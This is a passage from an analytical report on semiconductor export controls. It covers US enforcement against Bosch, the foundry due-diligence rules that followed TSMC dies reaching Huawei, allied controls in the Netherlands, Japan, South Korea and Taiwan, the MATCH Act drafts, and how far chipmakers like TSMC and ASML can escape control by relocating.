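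These warnings are stronger evidence of American reach than the fine. Non-American companies were passing BIS's requirements on to their customers years before BIS brought a case, and at least one was ready to lose business over them. Bosch, which had reported itself and cooperated, was fined half the value of the sales, or about 0.04% of its annual revenue, whereas Applied Materials, in another case that year, paid twice the value of its shipments, the legal maximum. The larger threat to Bosch was that, under the settlement, BIS could deny it all export privileges under the regulations for a year if it failed to pay. That would be serious for a company with some 490 subsidiaries and regional companies in more than 60 countries.

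The settlement shows how far BIS will apply the rule, but no court tested whether the rule is lawful. Bosch admitted the conduct and called the violations "unintentional", as Freifeld reported for Reuters. The settlement is weak evidence that BIS can find violations on its own, since the investigation followed Bosch's disclosure, which came after four years of sales.

### Foundries and packagers as gatekeepers

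A foundry knows who placed an order but may not know who the chips are for, a weakness in the Huawei rule that ordinary compliance checks could not fix. In 2023 and 2024, TSMC made processor dies (finished pieces of silicon before packaging) for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, and the dies ended up in Huawei's Ascend accelerators. In an August 2026 letter published by the House Select Committee on China, its chairman, John Moolenaar, put the number of dies in the millions and called Sophgo a front company (*Moolenaar*, 2026). Sophgo has denied doing business with Huawei. The matter became public in October 2024, after the Canadian firm TechInsights took apart an Ascend product and found TSMC-made silicon inside.

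BIS responded with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), usually called the foundry due-diligence rule. The rule shifted the burden of proof to exporters. When a foundry or packaging company wants to export a logic chip made with a 16- or 14-nanometre process or anything finer, BIS presumes that the chip is a controlled data-centre processor. Unless the company can overcome that presumption, it needs a licence wherever the rules require one for such processors. BIS also added 16 companies, including Sophgo, to the Entity List at the same time.

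The rule of January 2025 allowed three ways to overcome the presumption:

- The chip's designer has "approved" or "authorized" status with the US government.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and other restricted places, and attests that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- A packaging company on BIS's approved list does the packaging and makes the same attestation.

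The transistor count is a rough way to tell a large AI processor from a phone or car chip, which may use an equally advanced process. The packager has to be trustworthy because, after the dies leave the foundry, someone could join several small ones into one large processor. Packaging is the last point at which a company other than the customer can count what went into the product.

Approval and authorisation differ mainly in who checks the designer. A designer seeking approval applies to BIS, and a committee of government departments reviews the application. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the factors include the applicant's record on export controls, its ability to prevent misuse of computing resources and its relationships with other companies. Authorisation is a provisional status for designers from countries the United States trusts. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control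 Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025) describes the extra checks that foundries carry out on these customers and the reports they send to BIS. An extension issued in April 2026 gave designers until 31 December 2026 to apply for approval. After that date, applicants can remain authorised for 180 days.

A foreign foundry has to investigate its customers for the US government, and can lose orders if it doesn't learn enough about them. This gives BIS information it could not easily collect itself in a place like Taiwan.

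For more than a year it was unclear how much of this still applied. The licence requirement for sending advanced chips to most of the world had become part of the AI Diffusion Rule, a global licensing scheme, and BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that scheme. Lawyers at Miller & Chevalier considered the due-diligence rule still in force. Moolenaar's letter set out the other reading, under which TSMC might send unpackaged dies to an unvetted designer outside China without the new checks. The presumption that a chip is an AI processor would then have little effect, because it matters only when a licence is required for the chip's destination. Many companies appear to have followed the stricter reading anyway.

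BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026, removed the doubt by adopting one of the solutions Moolenaar had proposed. The rule formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule and created a separate licence requirement for foundries and packagers. They now need a licence to export an advanced data-centre chip to any destination if the chip's designer is neither approved nor authorised (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026).

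Under the same rule, attestations about the transistor count can no longer overcome the presumption for a designer located in, or with its ultimate parent in, China, Russia or another country in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. The same applies to designers from Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. These designers generally need approved or authorised status instead, even if their chips have few transistors.

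According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), BIS wanted to keep Chinese companies that could not buy or rent Nvidia's chips from having foreign foundries make chips they had designed themselves. An article in the South Korean newspaper Electronic Times, *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), adds that such a company might set up a subsidiary in Southeast Asia and split its design into pieces below the transistor limit.

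The change will also hurt some honest companies. The main users of the exceptions were small and medium-sized designers without approved status, according to the newspaper. Six of the 24 approved packagers are South Korean, including Samsung, and the newspaper expects the change to hurt them and Samsung's foundry. The extent of the harm is uncertain because designers can still apply for approval and foundries for licences.

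Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) points out that only designers based in countries in groups A:1 and A:5, or in Taiwan, can qualify as authorised. Israel is in neither group, so an Israeli company that designs advanced AI chips faces immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved it, because its foundry needs a licence for chips it could previously send to many destinations without one. This applies even if no one suspects the company of helping China. The rule gives BIS a say over which companies from a friendly country can use a foundry in another, even though neither the designer nor the foundry is American.

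### Sovereignty and the limits of enforcement

The Bosch case strengthens the objection that the United States is regulating business that belongs under other governments' authority. American technology had been used to create equipment that someone else built, which is a weak link by Voetelink's standard of a genuine connection. The Israeli example adds the practical complaint that a government's companies may need Washington's permission to buy from Taiwan, even though that government had no part in the decision to require it.

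The US government replies that American technology makes these products possible and that it may prevent their use against US security. In the December 2024 rule, BIS cites the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, under which the United States restricts exports that would add significantly to another country's military potential and so harm American security. BIS reads the Act's purpose as covering the products of American technology. It also argues that it designed its controls to affect advanced chip production without significantly disrupting commercial supply chains.

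This is a good answer to the question of whether BIS has authority under American law. It doesn't settle what Germany or Israel must accept, because Congress can't expand US rights under international law by passing a statute. The security argument is also weak for ordinary products like a motion sensor, which are the kind Teter has in mind. BIS's case for restricting a motion sensor depends on treating Huawei itself as the threat, so that even harmless supplies are a concern.

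As with Seagate, enforcement depends on what a company has within American reach. BIS can fine a company and cut it off from American tools, spare parts and software. Prosecutors can charge people who live in the United States or travel there. Bosch and TSMC are exposed in most of these ways. They also depend on suppliers that are exposed, which is why a packaging company warned Bosch about American law within weeks of the 2020 rule.

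A Chinese foundry that expects no further American supplies has much less to lose by breaking the rules. SMIC has made processors for Huawei, almost certainly with American equipment. As the 2020 rule is worded, those sales need a BIS licence, just as Bosch's did. BIS warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend chips could itself violate export controls, and companies with business in the United States have reason to heed that warning. But BIS can't collect a fine from SMIC's factories in China or send inspectors into them. Its main remaining option is to stop others from supplying SMIC, which requires the cooperation of companies in Japan, the Netherlands and elsewhere.

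BIS is trying to extend its reach by hiring more investigators and pressing foreign governments. Congress gave BIS an extra $44 million for enforcement in the 2026 budget year, and BIS has asked for another $215 million for 2027, enough to more than double its enforcement staff. Under the November 2026 rule, countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, new licence requirements for advanced chips and a lower status in the American export control system.

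## Will the Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea control what they host?

The Dutch and Japanese governments license exports of chipmaking machines, and they keep the most advanced ones from China. South Korea and Taiwan have put more effort into keeping manufacturing know-how at home. All four governments act under their own laws, and companies based there earn substantial revenue in China.

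### The Netherlands

The European Union keeps a common list of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, but its member states decide on export licences and enforce the rules. EUV machines are on the list because the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that coordinates such controls, agreed to include them. The Dutch government therefore needed no new law to keep them from China. According to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), the government blocked ASML's first sale there at the last minute in 2019, under heavy American pressure. ASML has never delivered an EUV machine to China. A later Dutch government could reverse the policy of refusing licences, although the requirement to have one is binding law.

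The Wassenaar list did not include ASML's more capable immersion DUV scanners, so the Netherlands needed a new rule to control them. In June 2023 the Dutch trade minister issued a regulation requiring an export licence for these machines, from the NXT:2000i model upwards, and it took effect that September. EU law lets a member state add such controls on grounds of public security.

The Dutch government can take export decisions back from the United States, as it did with two older ASML lithography machines, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. In October 2023 BIS began to require a US licence when ASML sold them to certain Chinese fabs. In September 2024 the Netherlands introduced its own licence requirement for both models, and ASML started applying to the Dutch government instead. Chinese chipmakers gained little from the change.

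The 2023 regulation shows that the Netherlands can control goods outside the Wassenaar list, and Japan also controlled such goods that year. *New Momentum, Old Problems*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, maintains that neither country can. It argues more convincingly that, after American tariffs and threats to invade a NATO ally, few Dutch or Japanese politicians want to pass further restrictions at Washington's request.

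Dutch export controls limit how many lithography machines China can add, but ASML still helps to keep the existing ones running. The machines need constant calibration, cleaning and new parts, and ASML keeps full-time staff at its customers' fabs to do this work. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* reports that the Netherlands and Japan both let their companies service machines in Chinese fabs, including models the companies may no longer sell there. American toolmakers are not allowed to do this work at China's advanced fabs.

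### Japan

Japan controls exports under its Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act. In July 2023 the economy ministry began requiring export licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment, including tools for cleaning, deposition, etching, lithography and inspection. The order does not mention China, but China is not among the 42 friendly countries and territories for which exporters can use a simpler procedure.

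Japan's 2023 order closed an obvious way around the Dutch list by covering Nikon's immersion scanners. Japan's strongest position is in resist processing tools, but the order covered these only if they were designed for EUV, and Chinese fabs have no EUV machines to use them with. Japan could slow Chinese chipmaking considerably by refusing to export the non-EUV versions, but Tokyo Electron and Screen would lose a large market and China would have a strong reason to retaliate.

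### South Korea

South Korea's main law in this area, the Act on Prevention of Divulgence and Protection of Industrial Technology, protects know-how. It lets the government designate "national core technologies", which include the processes for making advanced memory. A company that developed such a technology with public research money needs the industry ministry's approval before transferring it abroad. Other companies must notify the ministry, which can stop the transfer. A 2022 law on strategic industries requires approval for a narrower group of technologies, regardless of who paid for the research.

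These laws are binding, but they don't restrict who gets the chips. A buyer of high-bandwidth memory does not learn how to make it, so Samsung could lawfully sell it to Chinese customers until American rules blocked most of those sales. South Korea could impose a similar control, but it has shown little interest.

One reason is that both South Korean memory companies have large factories in China. Samsung makes storage chips in Xi'an, and SK Hynix makes working memory in Wuxi and storage chips in Dalian. China has jurisdiction over the buildings, while the United States, the Netherlands and Japan control the supply of much of the equipment. Washington used to give the two companies open-ended permission to bring in American-controlled tools. At the end of 2025 it replaced this with one-year permission, and CSIS notes that both companies have received one-year waivers for DUV machines. South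 Korea would therefore risk the United States refusing permission for more tools if it resisted US controls, and Chinese pressure on the factories if it joined them openly.

### Taiwan

Taiwan's government is mainly concerned with where its companies build their most advanced fabs. In April 2025, the legislature amended Article 22 of the Statute for Industrial Innovation to require companies to get the economics ministry's approval before investing more than a set amount overseas, or investing in countries, industries or technologies that the ministry designates. The ministry can refuse or attach conditions if the investment would harm national security or economic development. The legislature left the detailed rules to the ministry and the starting date to the cabinet.

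The fines are small for a company of TSMC's size. A company can be fined at most NT$1 million, about $30,000, for investing without approval, and up to NT$10 million each time it ignores an order to correct a harmful investment. TSMC has stronger reasons than the fines to obey, since most of its fabs are in Taiwan and depend on the government for land, water and electricity.

Officials use two formulas, "N-1" and "N-2", to describe how they will exercise this power. N stands for the newest manufacturing process used in Taiwan. Under N-1, a fab abroad must be at least one generation behind it, and under N-2 at least two. Taiwan has long applied N-1 to fabs in mainland China, through formal rules for reviewing investments there. When the legislature amended Article 22, the government presented N-1 as the standard for the rest of the world too. In late 2025 a deputy head of the National Science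 and Technology Council described the standard as N-2.

Article 22 contains neither formula. The statute requires approval, but the number of generations is stated policy, which binds TSMC only when the ministry writes it into a regulation or a decision on a particular fab. Ministers can therefore tighten or relax it without returning to the legislature. They also have some freedom in how they count generations. If TSMC's 2-nanometre process is N, its 3-nanometre process is N-1 and the 4-nanometre process it uses in Arizona is N-2. TSMC plans to make 3-nanometre chips at its second Arizona fab in 2027, which would satisfy N-2 only if Taiwan had a newer generation by then. That may depend on whether ministers count TSMC's next process, A16, as a new generation, since it is closely based on the 2-nanometre one.

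Two other Taiwanese laws are clearly binding. The National Security Act makes it a crime to pass "national core key technologies" to a foreign power, and the government's list of them includes making chips at 14 nanometres and below. The Foreign Trade Act controls exports of strategic goods. In June 2025 Taiwan's trade authority used it to put Huawei, SMIC and several of their subsidiaries on its own entity list, so Taiwanese companies need a permit to send them controlled goods.

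The listing probably changed little for TSMC, which had already stopped supplying Huawei in 2020. It matters more to smaller Taiwanese suppliers of equipment and materials, some of which have little business in the United States and less reason to fear BIS. Listing Huawei would not have stopped the Sophgo orders, because Sophgo was the customer on paper.

### What the MATCH Act would require

In April 2026 members of both parties in Congress introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act. It would give allied countries that make chipmaking tools a fixed period to adopt restrictions equivalent to American ones. If they did not, the Commerce Department would have to impose the restrictions on their companies itself.

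Senators had attached the bill to their version of the annual defence bill by late August, according to Chalfant (2026) in *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs*. On 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include it in the final package. Eastland reports in Business Standard that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the bill needed.

On the same day, Senate majority leader John Thune began the procedure for passing a larger bill that may include the defence package. He said the text might appear over the weekend of 5–6 December (Richman, 2026, *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA*). The parties were still arguing about whether the package should cut off funds for the war with Iran. By 5 December neither chamber had voted on it, and the MATCH Act was not law.

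The published drafts differ from each other, and the final wording may differ from them too. The table compares the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) with the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), which went before a House committee a week later.

| Provision | Senate bill | House committee text |
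|---|---|---|
| First list of tools and facilities | Within 60 days | Within 90 days |
| Time for allies to align | 150 days | 240 days |
| Possible extension | Up to 90 days | Up to 60 days |
| Condition for imposing US controls | Officials certify that diplomacy has failed and that delay would harm US security | Officials cannot certify that every ally has aligned |
| Servicing at covered facilities | Licence required, with a policy of refusal | Licence required |

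The bill would ban the sale of certain "chokepoint" tools countrywide to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. In the House text, a tool qualifies if none of these countries makes a version in high volume that is comparable in capability to the market leader's. Under the Senate bill, a Chinese tool is comparable if an advanced chipmaker elsewhere would be equally willing to use it, considering cost, speed, reliability and precision.

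The House text also sets a minimum list, which includes immersion scanners and everything in two existing American control categories. The committee's list is broader than the one in Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*, which describes DUV lithography as the only countrywide ban left after the sponsors dropped cryogenic (very low temperature) etching tools. Officials must also consider adding components such as light sources, optics and lasers.

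**Facilities.** A second set of restrictions would apply to particular sites in China and cover almost any item that American rules can reach. The Senate sponsors' summary, *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act* (Senate Democrats), lists all facilities run by Huawei, SMIC, Hua Hong and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. The House text defines the sites more generally and covers those that make advanced chips, certain facilities of SMIC, CXMT and YMTC, and any Chinese company that makes chipmaking tools.

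Chinese toolmakers also buy foreign parts, so including them is meant to hinder China's efforts to replace ASML and its competitors. Including CXMT could delay a Chinese supply of high-bandwidth memory.

Both versions exempt existing fabs in China from the countrywide ban if foreign companies own and operate them. Samsung's fab in Xi'an and SK Hynix's in Wuxi would qualify. A new South Korean fab in China would not, and an existing one would lose the exemption if its owner sold it to a Chinese company. BIS could still use its existing powers to refuse the yearly permissions.

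The House text defines servicing to include repairs, calibration, software updates, training, troubleshooting and advice on good maintenance practice, in person or remotely. Eastland reports that lawmakers have since softened the rule in the defence package, so that companies will need American permission to service restricted tools rather than face an outright ban. That is close to the House wording, and its effect would depend on how many licences BIS granted.

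If the president signed the bill at the end of December 2026, the Senate version would give allies a deadline of the end of May 2027, or late August with the extension. The House version's deadline would be late August, or late October with its extension. The U.S. House of Representatives' later draft, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), kept the House version's 240-day deadline and 60-day extension. To grant more time, officials would have to certify that the ally was already taking "concrete, verifiable steps" towards equivalent controls, and describe what they had done to stop China from stockpiling tools in the meantime.

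If an ally did not align, the Commerce Department would extend American jurisdiction to the ally's tools. The House text also lets the department act indirectly, by restricting American components that the foreign toolmaker needs or by ending current exemptions for Japanese and Dutch shipments. BIS would then write to the chief executives of the affected companies, explaining their obligations and the penalties for violating them.

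The Senate version leaves the administration more room to avoid a confrontation. Before imposing the American controls, officials must certify that they have exhausted diplomacy and that further delay would materially undermine national security, and an administration that disliked the policy could hesitate to certify this. Under the House version, the controls take effect unless officials certify that every ally has complied.

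If an ally later adopted equivalent controls, the United States could lift its own, much as the Netherlands took back the decision on ASML's two older scanners in 2024. If US officials then decided that the ally had materially weakened its controls, they would have 60 days to reimpose the American ones. The House text counts lenient licensing as weakening, so the Netherlands would still decide on licences but could seldom grant one for a covered tool.

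### The Dutch case

The Dutch government's first objection is to Washington intervening in foreign companies, which Prime Minister Rob Jetten called "a fundamentally wrong principle". Omroep Brabant's *Ook kabinet stuurt Amerikanen brandbrief over beperkingen ASML* reported his comment on 4 December, along with the Dutch cabinet's letter to Congress. The lower house of parliament had already sent its own letter. Jetten also considers the bill unnecessary, given the controls and agreements already in place.

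Other European governments have supported the Dutch position. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed", and that European controls had "no leakage". Both remarks are quoted in *US bid to extend China tech curbs comes at allies' expense*, from Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper with an obvious interest in a quarrel between the allies. The first also appears in Digi24's *Europa, în fața unui nou conflict comercial cu SUA*, a Romanian account of reporting by Politico. The Digi24 article adds that the White House told the Europeans that the bill was Congress's idea and that the administration had not wanted it.

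The second objection concerns ASML's income. China accounted for 29.1% of ASML's net sales in 2025 according to Zhang (2026), *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools*, or 27% according to CSIS. ASML expects about 20% in 2026. IO+ reports that critics of the bill put the possible loss at up to $9 billion in sales, while the figure usually cited is $1–1.5 billion in service revenue. The higher figure assumes that ASML would lose all its Chinese business, but under the published drafts, Chinese fabs outside the covered group could still buy machines that are not on the chokepoint list.

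ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, makes the third objection, that the restrictions would accelerate China's development of competing technology. A Chinese fab that can buy and maintain ASML machines has less reason to spend years working with an inferior local supplier. CSIS adds that selling indispensable equipment gives the seller influence over the buyer, and that the seller loses this influence once the buyer can do without the equipment.

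The memory makers CXMT and YMTC rely heavily on ASML's equipment. CSIS also warns that a sudden end to sales or servicing would reduce their output during a world shortage. American and European buyers would then pay more for memory, even if they never bought from either company.

### The sponsors' case

The bill's sponsors argue that American companies already bear these limits. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA lost business when the United States barred them from supplying and servicing China's advanced fabs, while competitors in allied countries could continue. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, calls the current system a patchwork that disadvantages American firms and lets Beijing use front companies to evade controls on named buyers. A countrywide ban would depend less on identifying the buyer.

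According to ChinaTalk, allied companies earn as much as 25% of their income from servicing tools in China, which seems far too high for ASML. If servicing accounts for $1–1.5 billion of ASML's possible $9 billion in Chinese sales, and China provides about 20% of its revenue, servicing there brings in roughly 2–3% of total revenue. The complaint about unequal treatment does not depend on the larger figure, because American firms are not allowed to earn even the smaller one.

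The sponsors argue on security grounds that servicing DUV scanners, like selling them, helps China make advanced chips. Chinese engineers have used the scanners to print such chips by exposing each wafer several times, and IO+ reports that Huawei's Ascend AI chips are made this way. The process costs more and yields fewer working chips than EUV, but it lets China make accelerators that the United States and its allies refuse to sell.

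John Moolenaar, who co-sponsored the House bill, responds to the point about substitution by saying that China will try to replace ASML whatever the allies do. On that view, Beijing will use the machines it can buy today to build an industry that eventually pushes ASML out of the market. Years of negotiations with the Netherlands and Japan have not ended the servicing, which gives the sponsors another argument. Pete Ricketts, the lead sponsor in the Senate, told Politico that he would not soften the bill to protect European industry.

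A statute would also limit which export controls an American president could relax in trade negotiations. At present the administration can relax most of them in a deal with China, as it did with the H200 chip. The House text of the MATCH Act would expire after five years, though ChinaTalk describes the act's controls as "almost immutable".

### Would it work?

The effect of restricting servicing is uncertain. ChinaTalk reports that some experts expect the affected tools to become inoperable within a year without foreign support, but doubts that China's fabs would stop. Most of the engineers who maintain the tools are Chinese employees or contractors living in China, and they could work for the fabs if ASML or Tokyo Electron left. Spare parts would be harder to replace. A scanner's laser wears out, for example, and the usual suppliers are Cymer, which ASML owns, and Gigaphoton of Japan. A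 Chinese company, RSLaser, might provide an alternative.

Given these details, the sponsors have the stronger case on lithography and the critics on other tools. Chinese etching and deposition tools are already close to what advanced fabs need, so a ban on foreign ones would mostly give Chinese toolmakers more customers. But CSIS estimates that domestic production meets only about 1% of China's lithography needs. A cutoff would strengthen the incentive to develop a Chinese scanner, as Dassen says, but that incentive is already strong and a replacement for ASML's machines is still far away. The restrictions could therefore do substantial damage for some years if BIS refused most servicing licences and parts did not reach China through other suppliers.

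The allies' reaction is harder to predict. In 1982 the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe. European governments told the companies to resume, and Washington withdrew the order within months. ChinaTalk doubts that this would happen again, because the United States has negotiated over chip tools for years and because European leaders considered the pipeline vital to their energy supply. ASML's sales to China, though very important to the company, matter much less to Dutch security.

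ASML would also struggle to follow a Dutch instruction to keep supplying China. It cannot finish an EUV machine without the light source developed in San Diego, and the House text names such components as a way to enforce the controls. But if the United States withheld the light sources, it would also stop deliveries to TSMC, Samsung and Intel, which would halt the expansion of the fabs that make America's own AI chips. Jetten would not say whether the Netherlands might use ASML's position to pressure Washington, but he did not rule it out, saying, "We have to be prepared for everything."

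## Which firms can relocate, and does moving free them from control?

A company that finds its government's export controls too strict could try moving to a country with looser ones. An AI start-up can do this by moving its staff, but TSMC would have to rebuild much of an industry in the new country. Moving seldom frees a company from its old government's controls, however, because that government usually has several legal grounds for jurisdiction over the company, and most moves remove only one or two.

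### What ties a firm to a place

The most obvious barrier to relocating is sunk capital, money the owner cannot recover by leaving. A chipmaker can't take its clean rooms with it, and replacing a leading-edge fab costs tens of billions of dollars.

Skill is also hard to move, because engineers learn much of what they need to run a fab on the job and could not write it all down. Patel, Lee and Koch (2025), in *TSMC Overseas Fabs*, report that TSMC has more than 83,000 employees, 87% of them in Taiwan. The company has set up 57 semiconductor programmes at 17 Taiwanese universities to train more workers.

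Those engineers depend on nearby suppliers. Cliff Hou, a senior TSMC executive, says the company can get anything it needs in Taiwan within an hour. Hsinchu Science Park, where TSMC has its headquarters, houses at least 189 chip-related companies. Proximity matters because a fab runs day and night, and a missing part or a contaminated chemical can spoil a lot of work.

Electricity, land and permits can keep a company where it is or push it to move. According to Patel and colleagues, permits take about twice as long in the United States as in Taiwan, where some approvals have time limits. Customers can also draw a company abroad. Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC’s A.I. Demand Surges* (2026) reports that TSMC's largest American customers are pressing it for more capacity, although Patel and colleagues think the real "customers" for its overseas fabs are governments worried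 about depending on Taiwan.

The law can prevent a firm from moving or continue to apply after it moves. Taiwan can refuse large overseas investments, and South Korea can stop a company from transferring certain technologies. American goods and software remain under US export rules wherever their owner takes them.

### Seat, staff, production and the next plant

The cheapest way for a company to move is usually to register in another country and leave its laboratories and factories where they are. This changes the company's nationality, but not a government's authority over the factories or the origin of the technology. BIS imposed a $300 million penalty on Seagate even though its parent company was Irish.

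Staff who move abroad take some of the company's knowledge with them. But American engineers remain US persons and may need a licence to help a Chinese fab make advanced chips. Any controlled technology they take abroad also counts as an export.

When a firm moves production out of a government's territory, its goods may still be subject to that government's export rules, depending on where the parts came from and what technology was used to make the goods.

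When chipmakers expand abroad, most build a new plant there and keep their old ones. This gives a second government authority over the new plant, while the first government keeps its authority over the rest. The company then has more governments to obey, although their relative leverage over it may shift over the years.

The table ranks types of firm by how quickly they could move most of their work. The times for AI developers, equipment makers and foundries are based on actual moves, while the others are rougher estimates from how long it takes to build teams and plants. The last column scores how much control the governments that had authority before the move would keep.

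| Type of firm | Speed | Hooks that would remain | Control left |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI developers | Fast: months | Founders, company registration, technology developed at home, access to chips | Medium |
| EDA and intellectual-property firms | Moderate: one to three years | Origin of existing software and designs, engineers' nationality | Medium |
| Chip designers | Moderate: one to three years | American design software, engineers' nationality, US rules on foundries | High |
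| Cloud companies | Moderate: several years, through new sites | Parent company's nationality, location of existing sites, origin of chips | High |
| Packagers | Moderate to slow: two to four years | US approval of packagers, location of existing plants | High for AI chips |
| Equipment makers | Months for final assembly; many years for a whole tool | Origin of parts and technology, engineers' nationality | High |
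| Memory makers | Slow: four years or more for each fab | Home approval for technology transfers, foreign tools | High |
| Foundries | Slow: about four years for a first fab; decades for the whole company | Home approval for investments, foreign tools, staff and research at home | High |

EDA and intellectual-property firms score lower on remaining control because their products are information. A company could gradually replace its American code with code written abroad by foreign engineers. The US claim would weaken with each new version, though existing programs would still count as American.

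Chip designers also work mainly with information, but they need a foundry. If an American designer of AI chips moved its seat to Israel, it would still need permission from Washington. Israeli companies do not qualify for the "authorised" status that BIS created for designers in January 2025, so TSMC would need a US licence to export the designer's chips unless BIS had approved the designer.

Memory makers rank just above foundries in their ability to relocate because Samsung and SK Hynix have run large fabs abroad for years, while TSMC keeps over 90% of its capacity in Taiwan.

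### TSMC in Arizona

TSMC first tried making chips in the United States in 1996, when it founded WaferTech in Washington State with three of its customers. TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, had expected costs comparable to Taiwan's and later called that expectation "extremely naive". TSMC took four years to get the fab working normally, and the fab's profit margin on identical products stayed 20–25% below that of the Taiwanese fabs.

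The company decided in 2020 to build in Arizona and, according to Chang, did so at the US government's urging. The first fab entered commercial production in late 2024, and the second is due to start volume production in the third quarter of 2027.

The early technical results were good. In October 2024 the head of TSMC Arizona said that yields were about four percentage points higher than at comparable fabs in Taiwan. Patel and colleagues caution that TSMC had already used the process in Taiwan for more than two years before transferring it, and that the Arizona fab began mostly with chips of about 100 square millimetres. Larger chips usually have lower yields because a single defect can ruin a chip, and Nvidia's processors measure close to 800 square millimetres.

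Quarterly profit at TSMC's Arizona subsidiary fell from NT$4.232 billion to NT$41 million (about $1.4 million) in the third quarter of 2025, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Arizona Hit by Q3 Profit Drop* (2025). TSMC scrapped wafers that quarter after a failure at a supplier's plant sent impure gas into the fab. TSMC uses its own gas systems in Taiwan but relies on an outside company, Linde, in Arizona.

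TSMC doesn't publish wafer costs by location, but its gross margin gives some idea of the difference. 吳 (2026), in *台積電法說會重點一次看！營收、獲利單季新高 德州擴廠有新進展*, reports that overseas fabs are reducing that margin by nearly 2 percentage points in 2026, and that TSMC expects the reduction to reach 3–4 points in later years. These figures spread the extra cost over the whole company. If the overseas fabs brought in a tenth of its revenue, for example, their own margin would have to be about 20 points lower than the other fabs' to produce a 2-point reduction.

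TSMC can afford this. Its gross margin was still 66.4% in the third quarter of 2026. Chang was thinking of fabs that had to compete on cost when he called the American effort to bring chipmaking home "a very expensive exercise in futility". The American fabs also give the US government insurance against losing those in Taiwan.

**The $265 billion commitment.** TSMC first committed $65 billion to US manufacturing, then added $100 billion in March 2025 and another $100 billion in July 2026. The US Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) puts the planned total at 12 fabs and packaging plants. Chan (2026), in *Taiwan’s chip superpower just pledged another $100 billion*, reports that the latest money will probably pay for four more fabs, which will make chips at 2 nanometres and below.

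The American government obtained part of this through trade policy. In January 2026 it agreed to lower tariffs on Taiwanese goods, and Taiwan promised to invest about $250 billion in American technology industries, a total that includes TSMC's spending. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wanted to bring 40% of Taiwan's chip supply chain to the United States by the end of President Trump's term.

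TSMC's own target was lower. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said about 30% of the company's capacity for 2-nanometre and more advanced chips would be in Arizona "after completion" of the plan, which then included six fabs. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to build 30% of its 2nm and more advanced chips* gives no completion date.

In January 2026 the Taiwanese economist Lien Hsien-ming forecast that less than 15% of TSMC's most advanced production would be in the United States by 2029. He reasoned that TSMC had only recently begun building its third Arizona fab, would struggle to start mass production there by 2029, and was still seeking permits for a fourth (IntelliNews, *Limited shift of TSMC’s advanced chips to US expected*, 2026).

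The two figures are compatible because Wei described a finished site and Lien described a particular year. Newer reports weaken one of Lien's assumptions. 周 (2026) writes in *台積電法說四大焦點 穩定軍心* that a third new fab, apparently the one in Arizona, could contribute from 2028. The July pledge will make little difference by 2029 if the additional fabs take as long as the first one did.

TSMC is also expanding quickly at home, which makes any given overseas share harder to reach. Observer reports that it has 13 plants in development in Taiwan and five or six overseas. Plant counts are only a rough guide to capacity, and these include packaging plants. But some of the overseas plants are outside the United States, so the new plants alone would not bring the American share to 30%. Lien's ceiling may be slightly too low, but 30% by 2029 looks unachievable.

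Because TSMC's Arizona fabs are on US territory, the United States can inspect them or give them orders without relying on the disputed direct product rule. Taiwan still has jurisdiction over TSMC as a Taiwanese company, and most of the company's research, staff and production remain in Taiwan. Most of TSMC's raw-material suppliers had not opened plants in Arizona by late 2025. If Taiwan stopped sending engineers and new processes, the Arizona fabs could probably keep working for a while, but they would fall behind.

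TSMC seems determined to keep control of its knowledge wherever it builds. It has sent teams to examine sites in Texas and discussed working with Terafab, a chip factory that Elon Musk plans with Tesla and SpaceX. Wei accepts that others might own part of a joint fab but insists that TSMC would have to run it.

Governments influence where TSMC builds its other overseas fabs. Its first Japanese fab makes older 28- and 16-nanometre chips, mainly for Sony, and its second is due to make 3-nanometre chips in 2028. A fab under construction in Germany will use older processes to make chips for Bosch and other European customers. In 2025 TSMC reportedly talked to American officials about building an advanced fab in the United Arab Emirates. Patel and colleagues report that the talks collapsed because Washington wanted sovereign control over the site and feared that technology would leak. Wei said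 afterwards that TSMC had no plans for a fab in the Middle East.

### ASML's threat to expand elsewhere

A company can also use the possibility of leaving to bargain with its host government. In early 2024 ASML threatened to expand outside the Netherlands. The region around its Veldhoven headquarters was short of workers, housing, space and electricity.

The Dutch government responded with a €2.51 billion package called Project Beethoven. It set aside €450 million for technical education up to 2030 and €80 million a year after that. It also contributed €718 million to roads, public transport and other infrastructure, and regional authorities added €340 million. Another €425 million was to help build nearly 20,000 homes, on top of 45,000 already planned.

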